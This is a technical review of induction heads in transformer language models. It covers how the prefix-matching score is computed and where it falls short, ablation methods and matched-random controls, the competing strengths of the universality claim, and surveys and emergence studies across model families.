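# Induction heads across transformer families: what the prefix-matching score detects and what causal tests show

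## Induction heads, in-context learning and the claim of universality

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, that continues repeated text. If a first name and surname appeared earlier in a document and the first name comes up again, an induction head raises the probability that the surname comes next. At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the mechanism in two-layer models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the mechanism might account for most of how much earlier text improves large models' predictions. Other researchers have since reported heads with the same attention pattern in many model families, and induction heads have become a favourite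 example of universality, the idea that different models learn the same internal mechanisms. Whether they are a good example depends on what "the same" means and which experiments count as evidence for it.

### What a head reads and what it writes

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. Between input and output, each position carries a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, since later layers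 can use what earlier layers added and the stream does no processing itself.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. Each layer contains several heads (12 in the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model), and each head has two halves.

One half determines which positions the head attends to. The head computes a query vector $q_i$ at the current position $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ at every position $j \le i$. The softmax function turns the dot products $q_i \cdot k_j$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The other half determines what the head writes. Each position supplies a value vector $v_j$, and the head adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$, where $W_O$ is its output matrix.

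Separate parameters determine where a head attends and what it writes, so a head can attend to the right token and still write something useless. Olsson and colleagues therefore require two properties of an induction head: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The prefix-matching score, which most surveys rely on, measures only the first property.

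### The two-step circuit

If each word in the text "Maria Lopez sealed the letter before Maria" is one token, the second "Maria" is the seventh token. When the model is at that token, a good guess for the next one is "Lopez".

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and writes the identity of that earlier token into the stream at the current position. The stream at position 2 then holds both the current token, "Lopez", and the previous token, "Maria". Position 3 likewise holds "sealed" and "Lopez".

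In a later layer, the induction head at position 7 forms its query from the current token, "Maria". Its keys depend mostly on the marks that the previous-token head left, rather than on the tokens themselves. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, which is marked "preceded by Maria". The head attends there, its value half picks up "Lopez", and its output raises the logit of "Lopez". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output feeds the later head's keys.

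A head in the first layer can compute its attention score only from the two tokens it compares and their positions. At that depth, the stream at position 2 contains the encoding of "Lopez", perhaps with its position, but nothing about the token before it, because no earlier head has copied information about "Maria" from position 1.

One-layer models learn a cruder kind of copying, which Elhage and colleagues describe with skip-trigrams. For example, at the word "in", a head attends back to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind". These associations come from training statistics, and a single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay". Induction heads don't need such associations. When Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a random string of tokens repeated three times, its induction heads still attended to the right places.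 The prefix-matching score grew out of this test.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well the two-step story describes real heads in two-layer models, and reported the result in a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's benefit to prediction survived. The previous-token head kept 99% of its benefit. For the induction head, a rule that attends only to exact matches, or to the first token when there is none, kept about 65%. Letting the rule match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution uncaptured even in a toy model.

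In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second way to form the circuit, which they call pointer arithmetic. At the second "Maria", an earlier duplicate-token head attends to the first "Maria" and copies its position into the current token's residual stream. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends to "Lopez". The induction head's attention pattern is the same in both circuits, so a score based on that pattern cannot distinguish them.

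### Two measurements called in-context learning

The larger claim about induction heads concerns in-context learning, and researchers use that term for two quite different measurements.

Few-shot accuracy is how often a model answers correctly after seeing worked examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model that has picked up the task answers "late", which it cannot copy literally because the word isn't in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks, and each prompt had ten worked examples followed by one query.

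Token-loss difference involves no task. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose that over many ordinary documents the loss averages 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 nats at the 500th. The token-loss difference is 0.4 nats, which means that with the longer context the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times the probability. Olsson and colleagues found a value of about 0.4 in trained models ranging from two layers to 13 billion parameters. (They subtract in the opposite order, so their figures are negative. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign and recommended the separate name.)

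Recognizing a repeated surname lowers a model's loss at token 500, but so does using anything else it can gather from the earlier text, such as the subject or style. In small models made only of attention layers, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the heads that were *not* induction heads increased measured in-context learning. They attribute this to the damaged model becoming worse at predicting tokens from general knowledge, which left more room for context to improve its predictions.

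Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measurements respond to different heads, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same difference in models with other designs. "Induction heads drive in-context learning" is therefore two claims, one for each measurement, and evidence for one does not support the other.

### Removing heads, and what to compare the damage with

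Researchers test whether a head matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution, and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which keeps the constant part and discards whatever varied with the text. The head may never have output zero during training, so some of the damage from zero ablation may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input rather than from removing information. Yin and Steinhardt chose mean ablation for this reason, but their findings also held under zero ablation.

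Details of the code can matter more than that choice. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program meant to zero single heads in GPT-2. The program zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads together, so it never removed any one head. The effects it measured for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the effects of correctly zeroing each head, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

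In their main ablations, Olsson and colleagues remove a head's contribution to later outputs but hold all later attention patterns fixed. A previous-token head contributes to the induction circuit by shaping a later attention pattern, so these ablations leave that contribution intact.

Removing any five heads from a layer may hurt a model, so even a correct ablation that does damage doesn't show that the chosen heads matter more than others. The usual remedy is a matched-random control, which Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, defines as ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers, with the same number in each layer and no overlap with the heads under study. If ablating the chosen heads does much more damage than ablating the random ones, it is no longer plausible that any heads from those layers would have had the same effect.

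Huang selected the five heads whose removal did the most damage on one half of a set of copying examples, then tested them on the other half. Removing them increased the loss by 0.412 nats, against an average of 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws had nearly as large an effect. But removing the same heads also affected an unrelated arithmetic task, and in a larger rerun Huang could not distinguish their selectivity for copying from chance (p = 0.274). The comparison with random heads showed that these heads mattered more for copying than others in the same layers, but not that they were specific to copying.

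The control group should not contain induction heads, so *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) excluded the 300 highest-scoring heads from its random draws. With large groups of heads, a layer-matched control cannot always do this. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a cluster of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model. Removing the cluster eliminated 97.1% of the model's gain from repetition. Removing a random group drawn from the remaining heads eliminated 2.9%, and removing a group matched by layer eliminated 90.5%. The layer-matched group is a poor control, however, because 222 of its heads belonged to the cluster, as those layers did not contain enough others.

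### Three strengths of the universality claim

The idea of universality comes from research on image-recognition networks, where the essay *Zoom In* proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Much interpretability research relies on this idea. If mechanisms recur across models, carefully analyzing one small model tells researchers something about others; otherwise, they have to analyze each important model separately.

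For induction heads the claim comes in at least three strengths, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim of universality is that every model has induction heads. To support it, researchers need to measure attention and copying in a wide range of models, but they don't need to ablate any heads. Olsson and colleagues made these measurements in 34 models in 2022. A single capable model without induction heads would refute the claim as stated.

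A stronger claim is that the heads do the same job in every model, which attention patterns cannot settle. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that for previous-token heads, the right attention pattern is necessary for the function but does not establish it. To test the stronger claim, researchers need ablations on ordinary text and on real tasks, with unrelated tasks for comparison. If "the same job" includes the same wiring, they must also trace what feeds the head's keys and queries, as the second route in GPT-2 shows.

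Whether circuits count as universal may then depend on how closely they are compared. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on a problem from abstract algebra. They could characterise the whole family of circuits that the networks used, but each network learned an arbitrary selection from that family, in an arbitrary order.

The strongest claim is that removing induction heads reduces performance by about the same amount in every model. Testing it requires applying the same ablation, measurement and matched controls to each model, then comparing the sizes of the effects. The presence of the heads does not predict the effect of removing them. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used the same attention screen to find previous-token heads in three models of similar active size, and removed them while the models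 completed sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". Pythia 1B's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points from 90.4%, while OLMo 1B's rose by 6 points and OLMoE 1B-7B's rose by 26.

Authors often conflate these claims, and the existing terms do little to separate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "weak" universality to mean that models converge on the same algorithms, and "strong" universality to mean that they converge on the same internal representations. Neither term covers causal weight. Yet Yin and Steinhardt are referring to causal weight when they write that their results challenge strong versions of universality, since their point is that the relative importance of induction heads changes with model size.

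Olsson and colleagues were more careful than many who cite them about the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning (measured by token loss). They rated their evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models, where they ran no ablations.

The way researchers search for induction heads creates another problem, which better ablations of the same heads would not fix. Researchers specify an attention pattern in advance, score every head against it, and select the heads with the highest scores. A high score can confirm that a head produces the known pattern, but a low score shows only that the head does not produce it on random tokens. A head that copies the meaning of a phrase, or encodes which task the prompt contains, might score low while contributing much to the model's in-context learning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic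 Interpretability* (2025) uses the phrase "streetlight interpretability" for a related habit, choosing tasks because they are simple to define and study.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that larger models have more heads and so more room for other mechanisms in which one head builds on another. If these mechanisms form during the same period of training as induction heads, they could together account for more of in-context learning above some model size. Prefix-matching scores would look the same whether or not this happened.

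## How the prefix-matching score is computed and what it leaves out

The prefix-matching score takes little compute. The researcher runs the model on a meaningless text and averages some of the attention weights that each head produces. This requires no ablations or new training, so it is practical even for models with thousands of heads.

### From random tokens to a score

1. Draw $N$ tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
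2. Write the same $N$ tokens again in the same order, usually with a start-of-text token in front of the whole string.
3. Run the model on the string and record every head's attention weights.
4. At each token of the second copy, take the weight that the head gives to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. The average of these weights is the head's score.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, write this out as a formula. If $a_{t,j}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $j$, and the start token sits at position 0, then

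$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} a_{N+i,\;i+1}$$

Position $N+i$ holds the second occurrence of the token at position $i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first occurrence. The sum stops at $N-1$ because nothing in the first copy follows its last token. Fedorchenko and Alumäe use $N = 50$ and average over 40 random strings.

In ordinary text, a head could attend to the right word because of grammar or a familiar phrase. Random strings remove those cues, leaving repetition as the only useful one.

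In a grid of attention weights with a row for each current position and a column for each attended position, the weights in the formula all lie on one diagonal, which *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls the induction stripe. Looking at the grid is a useful check on the average. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) did this for a small two-layer model, using strings of 16 positions whose second half repeated the first. During the second half, the second-layer heads attended mostly to the position seven places back, which is where the diagonal lies when $N = 8$. The first-layer heads attended one place back, as previous-token heads do.

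The start token gives a head somewhere to put its attention when there is nothing to match. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* found that the highest-scoring head in GPT-2 small attended mostly to the start token during the first copy. Olsson and colleagues note that without a start token, some heads that match prefixes on real text get anomalously low scores on random strings.

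Suppose $N = 4$ and the string is "lamp grey seven oak lamp grey seven oak", with no start token. The second "lamp" is at position 5, and an induction head there should attend to "grey" at position 2. At position 6 it should attend to position 3, and at position 7 to position 4. The table gives invented weights for three heads. The "inert" head attends to the right tokens, but its output does not affect their logits.

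| Head | 5 → 2 | 6 → 3 | 7 → 4 | Prefix-matching score | Average attention to the earlier occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Duplicate-token head | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Inert head | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The duplicate-token head scores close to zero because it attends one position too early, to the first "lamp" instead of "grey". The inert head contributes nothing to the prediction but scores slightly higher than the induction head.

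These numbers need a chance level for comparison. A head that spread its attention evenly would give a weight of $1/t$ to each of the $t$ positions available at position $t$. Without a start token, its score would be

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1}\frac{1}{t} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{N}$$

For $N = 50$, the sum from 1/51 to 1/99 is 0.678, and dividing by 49 gives a chance level of 0.0138. A start token adds one more position to attend to and lowers this to 0.0136. For the four-token example the chance level is 0.17, so very short strings make a poor test. But few real heads attend evenly. A head that always attends to the start token scores near zero, so a head can score several times the chance level with only a weak or occasional preference for the target.

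### Versions of the test

Olsson and colleagues compute the score on four consecutive copies of 25 random tokens, preceded by a start token, and average over ten examples. The head they define attends to the token that followed the current token in earlier copies, which is the token induction predicts next. Their description of the method mistakenly says "preceded" instead of "followed".

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) also use four copies of 50 tokens each and average over five strings. They took the procedure from *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), a study of the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B.

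With four copies of the sequence, a token can have up to three earlier occurrences, each with its own correct target. A head's attention to these targets can total at most 1, so if researchers averaged the individual weights, even a perfect head would score no more than about 0.5. Crosbie and Shutova report scores as high as 0.98, so they presumably add up the attention to all the targets at each position before averaging. With that method, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.016, close to its score with two copies.

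The choice of tokens varies too. Crosbie and Shutova leave out the most common 4% and the least common 4% of tokens, whereas Fedorchenko and Alumäe draw from the whole vocabulary. This could matter in a weak model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task with tokens of different frequencies. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, copied correctly 30% of the time when the tokens were fairly rare and 67% when they were very common. The four larger models reached at least 92.9% at every frequency.

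*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses two copies of 1,000 common tokens, a procedure it credits to earlier papers and to TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models. The formula is the same as Fedorchenko and Alumäe's, and the chance level falls to about 0.0007. Yet the paper reports an average score of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and says most heads score similarly. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in its immediate predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 0.3 or more. If both papers measured the same quantity, the average head in Llama-3.1-8B scores higher than about 97% of the heads in Llama-3-8B. Longer strings do not explain this, since they lower the chance level, and the paper gives no other reason. Until this difference is explained, a cut-off from one implementation should not be applied to scores from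 another.

Xu expresses the attention as a ratio. Each test text has 256 tokens: some filler, a random pair A B, more filler, and a second A at the end. Xu's selectivity ratio is a head's attention from the final A to B, divided by a baseline for its attention to other positions. The printed formula is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of target positions. With $T = 256$ and $k = 1$, no ratio could exceed 255, and Xu's cut-off of 50 would correspond to an attention weight of about 0.2. But Xu reports a ratio of 681 for an induction head in a model with 124 million parameters, and one of nearly 100 million for a previous-token head in Pythia 1B. The actual baseline is probably the head's measured attention to other positions, which Xu uses in an experiment with a smaller model.

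With a measured baseline, the selectivity ratio becomes very sensitive when a head's attention to the target is already high. If that attention rises from 90% to 99%, the prefix-matching score grows by a tenth, while the ratio grows elevenfold. Very large ratios therefore mostly reflect how little attention a head gives other positions.

### Cut-offs and the number of induction heads

Every version of the test scores each head on a continuous scale, so a researcher who wants to count induction heads has to choose a cut-off.

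A cut-off of 0.3 selects about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. Crosbie and Shutova use this figure to describe how specialised the heads are, but they ablate the top 1% and top 3% of heads. Fedorchenko and Alumäe block the ten highest-scoring heads in each of three models, which is about 5% of the heads in Gemma 2-2B but 1.5% in Llama 3.2-3B.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) measures how concentrated the scores are in a few heads by taking the top 2% of heads in each layer, rounded up. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this selects one head per layer, even if some layers contain no induction heads.

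Selecting a fixed number or percentage of heads is convenient for ablations because it keeps the groups comparable in size. However, it cannot show whether a model has induction heads, because some heads are selected even if all of them score low.

Xu chose a cut-off of 50 because ablating every head with a ratio of at least 50 in Pythia 410M reduced accuracy on the copying test to zero. Xu then checked this value in three larger models. To estimate how high a ratio can get by chance, Xu replaced the induction target with a random position that had no special role, drew 500 such positions per model, and took the 99th percentile of the resulting ratios. This percentile was below 2 in every model.

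The table shows how many heads pass each cut-off in four of Xu's models. The counts of heads above the null level are calculated from the percentages Xu reports, and a dash marks a count Xu does not give.

| Model | Total heads | Above the null level | At least 10× | At least 30× | At least 50× | At least 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 71 | – | – | 11 | 8 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 33 | 11 | 6 | 3 | – |
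| OLMo 1B | 256 | 12 | – | – | 3 | 2 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 70 | – | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Pythia 1B has 33 induction heads by the most generous rule and 3 by Xu's usual one. The cut-off also affects comparisons between models. Pythia 1B has nearly three times as many induction heads as OLMo 1B above the null level, but the same number at 50×. OLMoE's count hardly changes between 30× and 100×, so its induction heads form a distinct group. Pythia 1B's heads aren't so clearly separated, so any single count for it depends partly on the cut-off.

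Counts also depend on whether a head can have more than one role. One head in Pythia 410M has a ratio of 287 for attention to the first token and 124 for attention to the induction target. If each head is labeled only by its strongest pattern, this one counts as a first-token head. At least 70% of the heads in that model get the first-token label, so Xu screens all heads for induction separately.

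### Two quantities called "induction score"

Many papers call the prefix-matching score the induction score, but "induction score" can also refer to attention to a different position. Bayat Makou and colleagues study circuit discovery, in which an algorithm searches a model for a small set of connections that can perform a task. In their copying task, the input contains five tokens, an answer token, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five tokens again. The model has to produce the answer token.

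Bayat Makou and colleagues define the induction score in their appendix as attention from the final token to *its own earlier occurrence*, which is the pattern of a duplicate-token head. Under this definition, the duplicate-token head in the invented example would score 0.92 and the induction head 0.05. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out the difference and measure attention to the answer position separately, as "target attention".

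Bayat Makou and colleagues report that labels based on the two positions agree for 86.9% of heads, but most heads are not induction heads under either rule. Of the 1,088 heads in the five models, 100 attend to the answer position strongly enough to pass the usual rule, and only about 27 pass for the earlier occurrence, judging by the percentages in the appendix. A rule that labelled no heads as induction heads would agree with the usual rule on roughly 91% of heads. The two rules disagree on about 143 heads, more than the two groups combined, so they may select almost entirely different heads. This does not undermine the paper's conclusion about copying, because the researchers repeat that analysis with the 100 heads that attend to the answer.

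Other papers use different names. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* uses *anti-induction score* for attention to the earlier occurrence, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) calls the usual quantity a next-token matching score. Comparing results across papers requires checking which position each score measures attention to.

### What the head writes

Because the formula leaves out the value vectors and the output matrix, a head with a high score may raise the target's logit, leave it unchanged or lower it.

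Heads with similar attention can have opposing effects. Fedorchenko and Alumäe connected three language models to a speech encoder and found a pair of heads in each that attend to the same speech and read the same value vectors. The two heads write in roughly opposite directions (the median cosine between their outputs is between −0.66 and −0.79), so each partly cancels the other. These pairs attend mainly to the word just transcribed and are not induction heads.

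Olsson and colleagues measure copying separately from prefix matching, with a copying score. They run the model on 25 random tokens and convert the head's output directly into changes in the logits. They subtract the average change, discard negative values, and calculate what share of the remaining increase goes to the token the head attends to. They then rescale this share so that −1 means all of the increase goes to other tokens and 1 means all of it goes to the attended token.

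The copying score measures only the head's direct effect on the logits, not its effects through later layers. It also does not depend on which token the head attends to, so a head that copies from irrelevant places can score well. It is therefore most informative alongside the matching score, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* looks for heads with a large matching score and a positive copying score.

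Bansal and colleagues computed prefix-matching and copying scores for all 4,608 heads in OPT-66B and found only a small set with non-trivial values on both. Crosbie and Shutova cite this work as a reason to use prefix matching alone, because heads less relevant to induction often have high copying scores. This is a good reason not to select heads by copying score alone, but it doesn't justify skipping the copying test for heads that already match prefixes. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge in a footnote that their score is a proxy and that identifying a true induction head requires mechanistic verification.

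### Other omissions

The test contains only exact repetitions of random tokens, with no synonyms or paraphrases. The score therefore cannot distinguish a head that also matches similar passages from one that only copies literally. This is a serious limitation for the larger claim about in-context learning, because Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that induction heads, or circuits like them, also complete patterns when the earlier text only resembles the current text.

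The prefix-matching score also measures only attention to the next token. A word may consist of several tokens, and a head that copies the whole word's meaning might attend to its last token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* measures attention to that token with a separate last-token matching score. Heads that copy concepts tend to score highly on it, and each model in the study also has a few heads that seem to copy both concepts and individual tokens. The prefix-matching score would at best identify the concept-copying heads that also copy individual tokens.

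A head may also behave differently on natural text than on the random strings used in the test. Repetition is the only useful cue in those strings, but the same head may respond to many other cues in an article. The score doesn't measure how often a head follows the induction pattern in ordinary text or how much the model's predictions depend on it.

Finally, the score covers only the last step of the induction circuit. Previous-token heads score near zero, and so would the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2's alternative circuit. In Pythia 1B, no head passes both Xu's induction screen and the previous-token screen, although copying depends on both groups of heads.

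MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, have no attention weights and therefore no prefix-matching score. They may still be important for in-context learning. Bansal and colleagues could remove only about 20% of these layers from OPT-66B before accuracy on 14 language tasks dropped noticeably.

### How well other measures agree with the score

One argument for the score is that heads with the attention pattern it measures usually also raise the logit of the token they attend to. There is good evidence for this, at least for literal copying.

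Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, and that the relationship was stronger among the highest scorers. It held in small and large models, though the separation between heads was sharper in the small ones. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* also finds a correlation between next-token matching and token copying. Heads like the inert one in the invented example are possible, but these results suggest they are not typical among the top scorers.

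Measurements of the models' weights give similar results. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues calculated from the weights alone how strongly each head should match a token with the information written by an earlier previous-token head. This measure correlated well with the prefix-matching score. Their copying score also correlated with a measure based on the matrices that determine what a head writes. In larger models with MLP layers, Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly found that the heads that attended to the answer position had stronger connections to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did.

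Bayat Makou and colleagues also produced evidence that the next token is the right target for literal copying. They changed their task so that the answer came before the five repeated tokens instead of after them. Pythia-160M had solved 98.7% of the original examples but solved none of the reversed ones. In 94.2% of cases it predicted the token that had followed the first occurrence of the five tokens, as an induction head would.

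There is less evidence from more natural inputs, but it is mostly favourable. Xu removed the four heads in OLMoE that passed the 50× cut-off while the model read web text, and measured accuracy only at positions where the correct next token had already appeared. Accuracy fell 7.5 times as much as when Xu removed random heads from the same layers. The pattern also carries over to recorded speech, which is very different from the test input. Fedorchenko and Alumäe examined how heads in speech models that were selected on random text tokens attended to speech. Within the speech, these heads' attention peaked on the word about to be transcribed for 64–76% of tokens, compared with 45–56% for an equal number of heads chosen because they attended most to the speech overall.

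All of this evidence concerns high-scoring heads. These checks did not test whether low-scoring heads contribute to in-context learning in other ways.

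## Surveys of attention patterns across model families

The prefix-matching score takes little compute, so researchers have scored heads in far more models than they have tested with ablations. These surveys are the main evidence that induction heads occur across model families.

### The first sweeps

Olsson and colleagues scored heads in 34 decoder-only transformers, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half with MLP layers and half without. Another twelve had the same designs but were trained only on books. Six were larger, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The last four came from an experiment comparing ordinary attention with a modified form.

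High-scoring heads formed in every model with at least two layers but in none of the ordinary one-layer models, as expected from the two-step circuit. The one-layer models are a useful negative control because they were trained on the same data and evaluated with the same test.

Heads with high prefix-matching scores usually had positive copying scores too, but in models with more than 16 layers, a few had negative copying scores. Olsson and colleagues don't count these as induction heads and leave them unexplained, but a survey that measured attention alone would include them. The two scores can also rank heads that pass both tests differently. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a head that helps with translation scored 0.85 for prefix matching and 0.20 for copying, while a head that copies literally scored 0.75 and 0.89.

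All 34 models came from Anthropic. In a comment accompanying the paper, Tom Lieberum applied the same two-part definition to the openly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. When he repeated the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one head in GPT-2 XL attended from nearly every repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time.

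In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda extended the search to about 40 open models, including some he had trained for interpretability research. Each model appears as a grid with a column for each layer and a row for each head, and each cell's colour shows that head's prefix-matching score. The mosaic covers more models than the Anthropic sweep, but it measures only attention, not copying.

### Larger models and other architectures

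In *FlexModel*, Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023) searched for induction heads in the 13B and 70B Llama 2 models to demonstrate their software for inspecting models spread over several processors. They define an induction head by both attention and copying, but they scored only attention, using a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once. They call the high-scoring heads in the 70B model "candidates".

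*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studies a model with multi-head latent attention, a less common design in which all the heads in a layer compute their keys and values from the same compressed vector. It scored 192 heads on 50 short passages from children's stories, rather than on random tokens, and found five induction heads, all in layer 12. Previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5. The paper suggests that sharing a compressed vector makes it efficient for induction heads to form in one layer, but this remains a guess because only one model was tested.

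The table shows where surveys have found high-scoring heads.

| Source | Models | Position of high-scoring heads |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Attention-only, up to 6 layers | Last layer |
| Olsson and colleagues | With MLP layers, 5 and 6 layers | Mostly the second-to-last layer |
| Olsson and colleagues | 24 and 40 layers | Mostly the first half |
| Bansal and colleagues | OPT-66B, 64 layers | Layer 31 and above |
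| Choi and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, 40 layers | Early layers |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, 80 layers | Middle layers |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B | Various layers |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 12 models | Early-middle layers |
| *Through the Bottleneck* | Latent-attention model | Layer 12 only |

Some of this variation may come from the methods, since Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads and others look for high scores on a heat map. But different methods can't explain why the heads move from the last layer to the first half within the Anthropic sweep. An induction head has to come after the previous-token head it reads from, but otherwise seems to have no fixed place.

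The prefix-matching score also works on speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports similar scores across heads whether the input is a random sequence or a well-formed one. Some of the 50 heads that score highest on speech tokens are not among the 50 that score highest on text.

### Predicting when the heads form

Surveys of finished models do not explain why the models have induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tracked the highest prefix-matching score in each model during training. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters, varying the batch size (text sequences per update) and the context size (tokens per sequence). They also scored six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The highest score typically stays low at first, then rises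 steeply and levels off. Aoyama and colleagues treat the start of the rise as the point when induction heads emerge.

Across 35 models, the number of training tokens at that point was roughly

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context size. For Pythia, with batches of 1,024 stretches of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, which is 390 updates. For batches of 16 stretches of 1,024 tokens, it gives about 46 million tokens but 2,800 updates. Larger batches therefore make the heads emerge after fewer updates, though the model has read more text by then. Model size made no detectable difference (p = 0.97).

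The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by $B$ and $C$, so batch and context size appear on both sides of the comparison. In a stricter test, the formula explained 77–93% of the variance in the number of updates for models left out of the fit, which is still a good result. The evidence on model size is more limited than the range suggests, because every model above 350 million parameters is a Pythia model with the same batch and context size.

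Induction heads never emerged in the models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues estimated chance scores by simulating heads that spread their attention at random. To beat chance at the 1% level, a head had to score at least 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16, and no model had a head that did. More than 95% of the stretches of training text at these lengths contained no repeated pair of tokens, so an induction head had almost nothing to learn from.

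The researchers also held context size at 64 tokens and varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair, to separate the effect of repetition from that of context size. Scores rose more slowly as repetition became rarer, and induction heads didn't emerge when only 30% of sequences contained one. Whether a two-layer transformer forms induction heads therefore depends on its training text.

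### Predicting the score from the weights

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, looks for induction heads without running the model at all. The method applies to models with rotary position encoding, which rotate each query and key vector by an angle that depends on its position. The match between a query and a key then depends on the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens as well as on their content. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, and $R(\Delta)$ is the rotation for that distance, the matrix $G(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K$ determines how strongly any two tokens match. Bento measures how much this matrix changes with distance:

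$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\Delta \in D} \frac{\lVert G(\Delta) - G(0)\rVert^2}{\lVert G(0)\rVert^2}$$

Here $D$ contains the powers of two from 1 up to the model's context length, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. If $\rho$ is zero, the match between two tokens is the same at all of these distances. If $\rho$ is high, the head's attention can depend on distance, though it may not do so on a given text.

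In all four models that Bento tested, heads with a high prefix-matching score tended to have a low $\rho$. The table gives the rank correlation between the two measures and shows where the ten highest-scoring heads fall in the $\rho$ ranking.

| Model | Parameters | Rank correlation | Ten highest scorers lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | −0.74 | lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
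| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

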